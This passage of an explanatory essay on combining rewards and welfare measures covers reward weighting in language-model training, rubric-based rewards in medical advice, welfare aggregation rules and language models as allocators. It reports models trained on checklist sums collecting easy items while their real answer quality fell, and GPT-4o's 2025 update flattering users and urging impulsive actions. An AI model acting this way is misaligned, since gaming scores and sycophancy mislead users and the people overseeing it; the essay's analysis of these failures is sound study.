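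The obvious fix is to standardise each component and then multiply it by its intended weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO*. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Length is much easier to control than correctness, and within about 100 steps the model was earning nearly all of the length reward while its accuracy dropped. The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The share changed clearly only when they reduced the weight to 0.25.

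Here the weights failed because one reward was harder to earn than the other, and standardising does not change that. Weights can also fail for reasons specific to a model. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared equal weights on three qualities of a process diagram with versions that tripled one weight at a time. A Qwen model's diagrams partly changed in line with the weights, but a Llama model's did not do so at all and became simpler even when the weights favoured something else.

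Correlation between components also distorts the weights. Suppose a designer standardises and adds three measures, two of which are duplicates and uncorrelated with the third. The duplicated measure counts twice in the sum, so its correlation with the sum is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, against 0.45 for the third measure. A welfare index that contains both income and spending has a similar fault. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a method that removes the overlap before applying the weights. The method reached a higher training reward than Liu and colleagues' method with three or four correlated rewards, but was no more accurate on held-out tasks. When two rewards were nearly identical, it pushed down the one with the smaller weight.

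Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers, so the model could no longer make up for a wrong answer by keeping it short. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The designers had wanted a more accurate model from the start, even if it was sometimes long-winded. Under this rule, changing the weight on length also had a steady effect.

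### How cheap items pay for a critical one

Any weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a gain on one component can make up for a loss on another. This is often reasonable, as when a family accepts a slightly lower income for better health. It is unreasonable when one component is the whole purpose of the exercise, as in the medical advice that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined. In that study, training on a sum of checklist items raised the model's checklist score, or coverage, but roughly halved its score on the physicians' held-out criteria.

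The objective itself explains why a model would move in this direction. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer satisfies item $i$, and $v_i$ the item's share of the total weight. With positive items only, the expected reward is

$$v_1 p_1 + v_2 p_2 + \dots + v_m p_m$$

Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 adds $0.1 v_i$, however hard that was to do. On a list of 30 equal items, a wrong judgement of urgency lowers the score by a thirtieth, and two easy reminders, such as the one to stay hydrated, more than make up for it. Among items with equal weight, it is therefore rational to target the easy ones. The argument does not show that training must follow these incentives, but in a repeat of the experiment, the score on the physicians' criteria fell quickly, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

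This incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the checklist reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test changed the reward by only 0.3, because the checklist had no item against it. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by 1.1, so the effects of the risky test and the deleted advice are no larger than the noise. An answer that omits its main recommendation but names one more relevant item therefore scores higher.

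A designer can easily apply this test to other composite scores by listing changes that nobody would regard as improvements and calculating how many points each would add to the welfare index.

### Other explanations for the decline

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, but shortening its answers recovered almost none of the loss. The extra length therefore looks like a by-product of collecting items rather than the cause of the loss.

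Bias in the judge would not easily explain the result either. The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the same kind of answers on both sets of criteria, and one score rose while the other fell. With a judge related to the one used in training, coverage rose more, by 17.7 points, and the score on the physicians' criteria fell less, by 8.2 points. A third judge, from another family, gave much lower scores overall but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement score with physicians was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.65 between physicians, though it did clearly worse on complex answers.

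Judges do make a different error that can strengthen the same incentive. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had another model delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70 per cent. One criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge accepted a remark that guidelines vary between regions. This measurement error makes it even easier to get credit for an easy item, because the model need not do what the item requires, and a better aggregation rule would not remove the error.

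In the clinical study, training the model to imitate good answers from the same collection, instead of rewarding it for checklist items, raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3, so the training data did not cause the low score. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical items, gave formatting and duplicate items a weight of zero, and penalised needless tests, but the score was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights. Under the new weights, three hydration reminders could still make up for one missed critical item.

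### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

The study's alternative, called ProRubric, divides the items into between two and five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation: ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests, and deciding what the patient should do next. For each item, let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not; avoiding a penalised behaviour counts as compliance. The weight $u_k$ of group $k$ is the sum of its items' weights, ignoring minus signs. With $n$ groups, the mark $g_k$ of each group and the total reward are

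$$g_k = \prod_{i \text{ in group } k} q_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{u_1 g_1 + \dots + u_n g_n}{u_1 + \dots + u_n}$$

The product is 1 only if every item in the group holds. If any item fails, the product is zero and the group loses its whole weight.

For example, suppose three of 30 equally weighted items form a group, and the model meets each of two easy items with probability 0.9 and a critical one with probability 0.1. Under the plain sum, the expected score rises by 0.033 per unit of probability for every item. Under the grouped rule, if the items succeed or fail independently, the rate is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ for an easy item and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ for the critical one. Improvement on the critical item is therefore worth nine times as much as improvement on an easy one. Improving an easy item still raises the score substantially if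 the model is likely to meet the rest of its group.

In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description, and a judge gives one verdict per group instead of multiplying separate marks. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. In the editing test, naming an item now raised the score by only 2.2 points, and recommending a needless test lowered it by 5.8.

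| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, critical items upweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost on the physicians' criteria and had the highest coverage in the table. A judge without a checklist preferred it to the model trained on the plain sum in 83 per cent of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner, when both had to answer within 2,048 tokens.

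The model trained with ProRubric still scored far below the untrained model. Part of the gap reflects a real trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers left out much of what was on the checklist. The rest arises because ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so points for extra material in one group can make up for failure in another. The trained model's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Grouping leaves a handful of scores that can offset one another, instead of about 30.

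Putting everything in one group would prevent such trade-offs, but a rule that strict often gives the policy nothing to learn from. With a single group, all the answers in about two thirds of the batches received the same reward, so every advantage in those batches was zero. This version scored 36.9 on the physicians' criteria, practically no better than ProRubric, and its coverage was lower. All-or-nothing marking does not seem to be essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, and a version in which a judge gave the whole checklist one overall mark did about as well. None of these versions scores each small item separately and then adds up the results.

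The benefit also depends on the subject. On a common set of general criteria, training with the plain sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the items without rewriting them recovered little of the loss. Many of those items require a full derivation, so a response that only mentioned them already received no credit. ProRubric also did worse than the plain sum on a benchmark of research questions, where marking rewards broad coverage. Designers can also restrict compensation by setting hard limits on individual components or by using Rubric Dropout, which omits criteria at random during training.

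### An added reward at OpenAI

Adding a new component can weaken the old ones even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a model trains on a single reward, so that the reward's correlation with the training signal is 1. If developers add an uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation, the old reward's correlation with the training signal falls to 0.71. If the two rewards instead have a correlation of −0.5, because answers that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, the old reward's correlation with the signal falls to 0.5.

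In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

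OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

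Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the combined model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial. But such trials are partly measured by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward used, so a model trained to please users was likely to pass. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when test results are good.

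The explanation fits the arithmetic above, but it is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company didn't publish the weights of its rewards or how much each one varied. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the new reward. The new reward probably contributed, but no one outside the company knows how much.

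### Working backwards from a policy to its weights

If written weights don't reliably predict what a policy will do, an auditor can calculate which weights would justify the policy's choices. The economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor households. They described the results in *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026).

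Their method needs an estimate of how much each household gains, because a ranking alone doesn't show whose gains the planner values more. For example, a programme might give a farming family and a town family the same priority, even though the payment would raise the farming family's monthly spending by 100 pesos and the town family's by only 50. A planner who valued every peso equally would put the farming family first. Equal priority makes sense only if the planner values a peso twice as much when it goes to the town family.

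PROGRESA had introduced its payments in stages across 506 villages as part of a randomised trial, so the economists could estimate the programme's effects on consumption, children's health and school attendance for different kinds of household. The programme ranked households by a poverty score whose construction was somewhat opaque. Indigenous households ranked about 60 per cent higher on this score, but they also gained much more from the payments, especially in consumption. After the economists allowed for these larger gains, the implied value placed on indigenous households was −0.17, which is some evidence that the programme slightly disfavoured them despite their higher ranking.

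Other weights were closer to what one would expect of an anti-poverty programme. The ranking implied a higher weight for households that were poorer, larger or headed by someone with less education. It also implied a higher value for consumption, relative to the other outcomes, than the households themselves placed on it. The economists call this paternalism and suggest that officials may have worried about parents spending too little on their children.

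The same calculation could show a learned policy's trade-offs before anyone adopts it, provided that a pilot study has measured who benefits and by how much. Omitted measures would still be a problem. If indigenous households also gained something that the trial did not record, such as better housing, the calculation would understate their benefit, and part of the reason for their high ranking would wrongly appear to be favouritism. Errors in the estimated gains would also distort the implied weights.

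In 2023 the economists asked residents of Mexico what they would value in a programme like PROGRESA. The answers mostly matched PROGRESA's implied weights, except that residents wanted to favour indigenous households. A policy based on the survey answers would produce nearly the same average consumption, sick days and school attendance as PROGRESA, so an official who compared only those averages could miss the disagreement over who should benefit.

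## Combining the welfare of different people: which allocations each rule favours

Even a planner who could measure everyone's welfare exactly would need a rule for combining it into one score, and different rules favour very different allocations. So better data would not settle the disagreement between PROGRESA's ranking and the residents' survey answers.

### The main rules

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's welfare, while Nash welfare multiplies it. Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 solution to bargaining problems maximises a product of this kind. Maximin counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. People often call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, although his own principle concerned basic goods such as income and opportunities rather than welfare.

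Suppose a planner has 100 units of a resource to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana gains 1.0 points of welfare from each unit and Ben gains 1.1.

Under the sum, moving a unit from Ana to Ben always adds 0.1, so Ben gets all 100 units. Under Nash welfare, if Ana gets $x$ units, the score is $x \times 1.1(100 - x)$. The factor of 1.1 multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect which allocation is best, and the score is highest when each person gets 50 units. Under maximin, units go to whoever is worse off until $x = 1.1(100 - x)$. Ana then gets about 52.4 units and Ben 47.6, and both have a welfare of 52.4. Total welfare is 110 under the sum, 105 under Nash welfare and 104.8 under maximin, so making welfare equal lowers the total by less than 5 per cent.

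All three rules belong to one family, the $p$-means, which Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use to define fair objectives for learned policies. For $n$ people with welfare $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the score is

$$W_p = \left( \frac{v_1^p + \dots + v_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the average, which ranks allocations as the sum does when the number of people is fixed. As $p$ approaches 0, the score approaches Nash welfare (strictly, the $n$th root of the product), and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches maximin. A lower $p$ means a stronger aversion to inequality.

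At the best allocation for a $p$ below 1, moving a sliver of resource between Ana and Ben leaves the score unchanged. If $a$ is each person's gain per unit and $x$ their number of units, that condition works out as

$$\frac{x_{\text{Ben}}}{x_{\text{Ana}}} = \left( \frac{a_{\text{Ben}}}{a_{\text{Ana}}} \right)^{p/(1-p)}$$

The table applies this formula to the original example and to a harsher one, in which Ana gains 0.01 per unit and Ben gains 1.0.

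| Rule | Units for Ana and Ben (gains 1.0 and 1.1) | Units for Ana and Ben (gains 0.01 and 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum ($p = 1$) | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 29.8 and 70.2 | 0.0 and 100.0 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 47.6 and 52.4 | 1.0 and 99.0 |
| Nash welfare ($p = 0$) | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| $p = -1$ | 51.2 and 48.8 | 90.9 and 9.1 |
| Maximin | 52.4 and 47.6 | 99.0 and 1.0 |

In the harsher example, maximin gives Ana 99 units and leaves both people with a welfare of about 0.99. Total welfare is about 2, which is 98 per cent below the possible 100. When the two people were alike, the same rule reduced the total by 5 per cent. A designer who tests a rule only on people with similar needs will learn little about how it affects people with very different needs.

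### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gets enormously more utility from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything. The table shows that Ben's advantage of only 10 per cent is enough to produce this result, as long as each extra unit is worth as much as the last.

Utilitarians usually reply that real people don't work like this. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, an essay on the thought experiment, explains that utilitarianism favours sharing in practice because people get less out of each additional unit. Suppose welfare grows with the square root of the units received, so that Ana's is $\sqrt{x}$ and Ben's is $1.1\sqrt{100 - x}$. Maximising the sum then gives Ana about 45 units and Ben about 55, a split few people would find monstrous.

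The reply depends on people being fairly similar as well as on diminishing returns. If Ben's multiplier were 100 instead of 1.1, Ana would get a hundredth of a unit. The reply also applies to a learned policy only if the score used in training includes the diminishing returns. A health service may know that a patient's tenth appointment does less good than the first, but if its score counts appointments, the policy gets equal credit for all ten.

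Some utilitarians reply to Nozick's monster with the case of a person in such terrible pain that each unit of medicine relieves more suffering than it would in anyone else. Most people would happily give that person nearly all the medicine, so they accept that one person's interests can sometimes outweigh those of many. They may object to the monster because it is already so well off. That is the prioritarian view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) places this view between the sum and maximin.

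Maximin has its own version of the utility monster. In the harsher example, Ana receives almost everything and gains almost nothing from it. Nozick objected that Rawls's theory was too risk-averse, and the economist John Harsanyi argued that it could not serve as a basis for morality.

### What axioms can settle

Economists try to narrow the choice by stating properties that any fair rule should have. One of these, the Pigou–Dalton principle, says that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, should raise the score. The sum fails this test because such a transfer doesn't change it. According to Fan and colleagues, every $p$-mean with $p$ below 1 passes.

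Maximin ignores transfers between two people who are both above the minimum, because these don't change the minimum, as Weng (2019) points out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. For the same reason, it ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off person. Comparing the second-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are tied, then the third, and so on, fixes both faults. But this version still ranks a society in which everyone has 1 above a society in which one person has 0 and everyone else has 100, which Weng calls debatable.

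Nash welfare has the strongest axiomatic support. Multiplying one person's welfare by a constant multiplies every allocation's Nash welfare by the same factor, so the best allocation does not change. The rule can therefore be applied without deciding whether a point of Ana's welfare is worth the same as a point of Ben's. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) credits Kaneko and Nakamura with proving in 1979 that Nash welfare is the only rule that satisfies the classical axioms without such comparisons. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a similar result by Mandal and Gan for reinforcement learning with several agents.

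The drawback of this property is that Nash welfare gives the same even split in both columns of the table. In the more extreme example, Ana's 50 units raise her welfare by half a point but would have raised Ben's by 50. Someone who thinks welfare can't be compared between people has no reason to object to this, but anyone who thinks a doctor can tell which of two patients a drug will help more should find the even split hard to defend.

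Nash welfare also depends on which level of welfare counts as zero. If anyone has zero welfare, the product is zero however well off everyone else is, and negative values make it meaningless. To avoid this, programmers often add a small constant to each person's welfare, as Fan and colleagues do, but this can make the rule favour extremes it would otherwise avoid. With 5 added to each person's welfare in the harsher example, the even split scores $5.5 \times 55 = 302.5$ and giving everything to Ben scores $5 \times 105 = 525$, so Nash welfare now favours the same extreme as the sum. The constant does no harm if it is tiny compared with everyone's welfare, but a designer should check that it is.

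### Why weighted sums send policies to corners

Choosing among policies whose actions may unfold over months has a similar geometry to dividing 100 units. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the average welfare it produces for each person. A planner who can run either of two policies can also choose between them at random, with any probabilities, and the average result lies on the line joining their points. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its members. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that with finitely many states and actions, and later rewards discounted, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that never chooses its actions at random.

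With two people, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The sum is greatest on the outermost such line that still touches the shape. That line touches the shape at a corner, or occasionally along a whole edge with a corner at each end. Changing the weights tilts the line, but the best policy usually stays at the same corner until it jumps to another. In the original example, weights of 0.52 on Ana's welfare and 0.48 on Ben's give Ben everything, and weights of 0.53 and 0.47 give Ana everything.

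A corner of the polytope can be an allocation in which everybody gets something. When returns diminish, the polytope may have many corners, some of them quite balanced. The risk of an extreme allocation is greatest when the polytope has long flat edges, as it does when returns are constant.

A strictly concave score has curved level lines, which can touch a flat edge between its endpoints. Nash welfare selects such a point when it splits Ana and Ben's units evenly. The selected policy can still be simple, since according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best policy for any strictly increasing score of $K$ average results can be a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies.

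A rule can be averse to inequality and still produce jumps in the allocation. Weng thinks that the right rule depends on the application, and gives the generalised Gini rule as an illustration. This rule sorts people from worst off to best off and gives larger weights to the worse off. Its level lines are made of straight pieces. In the original example, weights of 0.52 on whoever is worse off and 0.48 on whoever is better off still give Ben everything, but at 0.53 and 0.47 the allocation jumps to complete equality. In Weng's simulation of a junction with eight lanes, training traffic lights on this rule made waiting times much more even across lanes but raised the average wait by 1.5 per cent, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps.

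Sometimes no choice of weights makes a weighted sum favour the balanced option. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi with three time steps before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each, because moving between them takes a step. If rides in A have weight $w$ and rides in B have weight $1 - w$, these options score $3w$, $2(1 - w)$ and 1. One ride in each scores highest only if $w$ is both below a third and above a half, which is impossible.

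Fan and colleagues trained agents to gather gold, gems and swords in a simulated world. The agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards tended to neglect swords. When they raised the reward for a sword to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. An agent trained for Nash welfare gathered a balanced mix under both sets of rewards. Designers who find that a policy neglects one group will be tempted to raise that group's weight, but the policy may then neglect another group instead.

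### Training a policy for Nash welfare

If the taxi tosses a coin each day to choose between serving only A and serving only B, it averages 1.5 rides a day in A and 1 in B. Both averages are at least as high as when it serves both neighbourhoods every day, with one ride in each. But the coin toss leaves one neighbourhood without a taxi every day. The Nash welfare of its averages is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 1} \approx 1.22$, while the average of its daily Nash welfare is zero. Serving both neighbourhoods scores 1 on either measure.

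Fan and colleagues calculate welfare separately for each run and maximise the average, so a policy that is unfair to different people on different runs does not count as fair. This choice is debatable for taxi rides, since good and bad days may even out. It is easier to justify for a school place or a donated liver, because most people will need one at most once and a bad outcome is unlikely to be offset later.

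This stricter objective is much harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove this using the problem of dividing indivisible items among people to maximise Nash welfare, which was already known to be hard. They turn each item into a state in which each action gives the item to one person. The run ends after the last item, so a policy is a way of dividing the items, and any method that could quickly find a nearly optimal policy could also quickly find a nearly optimal division. Approximating the best division more closely than some fixed margin of error is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method works in every case. The result holds even when nothing in the environment is random. Maximising the Nash welfare of average results avoids the problem because a person can receive half an item on average.

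The best policy also has to depend on what each person has already received. Suppose Ana has 0 points so far and Ben has 10, and the policy can either give each of them 1 more or give Ana 10 more. Giving each of them 1 has the higher product if only future rewards count ($1 \times 1$ against $10 \times 0$), but giving Ana 10 has the higher product once past rewards are included ($10 \times 10$ against $1 \times 11$). Standard reinforcement learning methods usually condition on the current state alone. Fan and colleagues construct a case with $n$ people in which no policy without memory can achieve an expected Nash welfare above $1/n$, although a policy with memory achieves 1.

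The Welfare Q-Learning algorithm keeps a running total of each person's rewards and picks the action with the highest estimated welfare, counting both past and future rewards. Its estimates converge, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal. In a simulated taxi service, it had the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested and the second-highest total reward. The weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, even with the weights that gave it the best Nash welfare, because it concentrated on the easiest routes.

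Peng and colleagues' method is guaranteed to be near-optimal for smooth scores and a small, fixed number of people or groups. It rounds past rewards to points on a grid. With ten levels per person, it has to track 100 combinations for two people and a trillion for twelve, so it is better suited to balancing a few districts than thousands of patients.

A fairer division can reduce total output. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares trained agents in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. The learners with the highest total harvest gathered 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65, while those with the highest Nash welfare, 270, gathered 1,353 apples, about 4 per cent fewer. In another game, Commons Harvest, the settings with the highest Nash welfare made the agents equal by cutting production to the level of an ordinary learning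 algorithm. These comparisons select among agents that had already been trained, so they show what was achievable in each game, not what training directly on Nash welfare would have produced.

### Helping the worst off over the long run

Equality always lowers total welfare in the examples with Ana and Ben, which describe a single division, but it can raise total welfare over many periods. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, ICLR 2025) models a planner who can help $M$ out of $N$ people in each period. A person who gets help gains $f$ on average, and a person who doesn't loses $g$. The model assumes that richer people gain at least as much from help as poorer people, and lose no more without it. It also assumes that the highest and lowest possible values of $f$ and $g$ are the same for everybody.

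A Rawlsian policy helps the people with the lowest welfare. A utilitarian policy, as Wu and colleagues define it, helps those for whom help makes the largest immediate difference. Write $f^+$ for the largest possible gain, and $g^-$ and $g^+$ for the smallest and largest possible losses. Under a survival condition, average welfare eventually grows in each period by

$$\text{Rawlsian: } \frac{M}{N} f^+ - \frac{N-M}{N} g^- \qquad \text{utilitarian: } \frac{M}{N} f^+ - \frac{N-M}{N} g^+$$

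The formulas for the utilitarian and Rawlsian policies differ only in how much people lose when they get no help. The utilitarian policy ends up helping the same $M$ people forever, because each round of help makes them richer and so better candidates for the next. Everyone else falls to the welfare levels at which these losses are largest, whereas the Rawlsian policy raises everyone to the levels at which they are smallest.

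The survival condition roughly requires a budget large enough to sustain everyone. In this model, it is $M f^- > (N - M) g^+$, where $N$ is the number of people, $M$ is the number helped each period, $f^-$ is the smallest possible gain from help, and $g^+$ is the largest possible loss without it. Suppose two of ten people are helped each period, and help raises a person's welfare by 10 to 12 points, while going without lowers it by 1 to 2. The condition holds because $2 \times 10$ exceeds $8 \times 2$. Average welfare then grows by 1.6 points a period under the Rawlsian policy and by 0.8 under the utilitarian one.

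Two people would much prefer the utilitarian policy, under which they gain 12 points a period and the other eight lose 2 each. Under the Rawlsian policy, all ten gain 1.6.

The result is also less damaging to utilitarianism than it may seem, because Wu and colleagues judge both policies by average welfare, which is the utilitarian's own standard. The policy that does worse is the one that always takes the largest immediate gain. A policy trained to maximise the sum over a long enough period could in principle learn to help the poorest. Choosing people at random gives the same long-run average as the Rawlsian policy, so the benefit comes from not abandoning anyone rather than from any special return on helping the poor.

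Which kind of policy does better depends on the assumptions. If the budget is too small for any policy to keep everyone afloat, the utilitarian policy does at least as well in the long run. In simulations, the two kinds of policy tied when losses were the same at every level of welfare, and the utilitarian policies did better when richer people lost more. If people differ too much in how they respond to help, either kind can do better. Another simulation took its starting incomes from a US household survey but used invented gains and losses. The utilitarian policies led for the first few hundred steps and then fell behind, so anyone choosing from a short pilot would have picked the wrong policy. Wu and colleagues see a utilitarian shift in Austria, which in 2020 introduced an algorithm that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and directed the most support to those with middling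 chances.

### How language models allocate

A language model can make allocations without anyone explicitly choosing a rule, but its decisions will still favour some people over others. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models distributed mathematics problems and factual questions among 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each model worked through 63 sequences of 50 tasks, and failed tasks went to another recipient. After every round, the model saw the group's return (correct answers relative to their cost) and the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient had received. The coefficient is 0 when all recipients have the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one recipient has them all.

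The final score is the return multiplied by equality, defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Shi and colleagues also tested simple rules that allocate without a language model.

| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: favour the top performers | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| Simple rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
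| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (model with the highest return) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

All 20 models tested by Shi and colleagues distributed less equally than random choice, but none came close to the return from favouring the top performers. This is a less favourable result than the paper's conclusion that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism. GPT-5-High produced a very unequal distribution for a return only slightly higher than that of the most equal rule. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice. This is partly because each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability, and several models that did badly kept relying on the rating after the results had contradicted it.

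Shi and colleagues defined the score as a product so that no allocator could do well by sacrificing equality for efficiency. However, the rule that favours top performers has an equality of only 0.25 and still outscores every language model, because a high enough return can offset a great deal of inequality even when the score is a product.

Small changes to the instructions changed the allocations. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each decision in a single sentence, the equality of its allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. Across ten models, threatening a penalty for inequality raised equality by an average of 0.08 and lowered the return by 6.26. The models date from 2025 and the recipients were programs with little or no welfare, so the scores matter less than their sensitivity to the instructions. An organisation that relies on a model's default has not deliberately chosen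 a rule, and rewording the prompt may change which rule the model follows.

### Keeping the rule outside the model

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues do not let the language model choose the rule. They designed their system, the Social Choice Language Model, for problems like ARMMAN's. ARMMAN is an Indian non-profit that sends mothers health information in weekly automated voice messages, and its health workers can phone only a limited number of mothers each week to encourage them to keep listening. A worker might ask the system to prioritise both low-income and older mothers, two groups that may hardly overlap.

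A language model turns the request into 20 candidate reward functions, written as code. A scoring component estimates how well each candidate serves each part of the request, either by simulating the resulting phone calls or by asking a language model for a rating. A component called the adjudicator then picks a candidate using the sum, Nash welfare or maximin, whichever the user has selected. Anyone can inspect the scores to see why the adjudicator chose that candidate.

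In an earlier system, the language model also made the final choice. It sometimes picked a candidate that heavily favoured one group, and sometimes one that was worse for both groups than another candidate on the list. Verma and colleagues compared the systems on 12 two-part requests, in simulations with 2,100 beneficiaries and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. With simulated scores, the new system produced a larger total gain for the two groups than the earlier one, and a larger gain for the group that benefited less, whichever welfare rule it used.

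The separation mattered most when users also asked for no side effects on other groups. Adding that request to the earlier system's prompt cut the combined gain for the prioritised groups from 6.8 per cent to roughly zero and barely reduced the side effects. The new system treated the request as another item to score. Its combined gain was 15.4 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent without the request, and its measure of side effects fell from 0.316 to 0.099. The data on how beneficiaries behave without a call came from ARMMAN, but the effects of the calls were synthetic, so these gains are not evidence of what would happen in the field.

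The adjudicator tolerates some error in the scores. Suppose each estimated score is between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times the true one, with $\alpha$ no greater than 1. The chosen candidate's true welfare is then at least $\alpha$ times its estimated welfare. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, which is at least $\alpha$ times the best candidate's true welfare. The loss is therefore at most a fraction $1 - \alpha^2$ of the best candidate's true welfare, or 19 per cent when $\alpha$ is 0.9. This bound holds for every rule in the $p$-mean family, but only relative to the best of the 20 candidates on the list.

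The rule in this system combines the parts of a request, not the welfare of individuals. Under maximin, the adjudicator protects whichever part is least satisfied, such as priority for older beneficiaries, rather than the worst-off beneficiary. An older woman may still never get a call if it is unlikely to change how much she listens.

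## Training the policy: how stronger optimisation turns small errors into large losses

The system built for ARMMAN chose among 20 candidate rewards, and its losses were limited as long as every estimated score stayed within a fixed proportion of the true one. Training compares far more than 20 options, and designers rarely know how large the errors in their score can get. As the search widens, the top-ranked option may rank first mostly because its score is too high.

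### Selecting for error

Write an option's score as $S = W + X$, where $W$ is intended welfare and $X$ is the error in the measurement. An option can score highly because $W$ is high or because $X$ is, so choosing the highest score selects for both. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_W^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ and averages of zero, the expected welfare of an option with score $s$ is

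$$E[W \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

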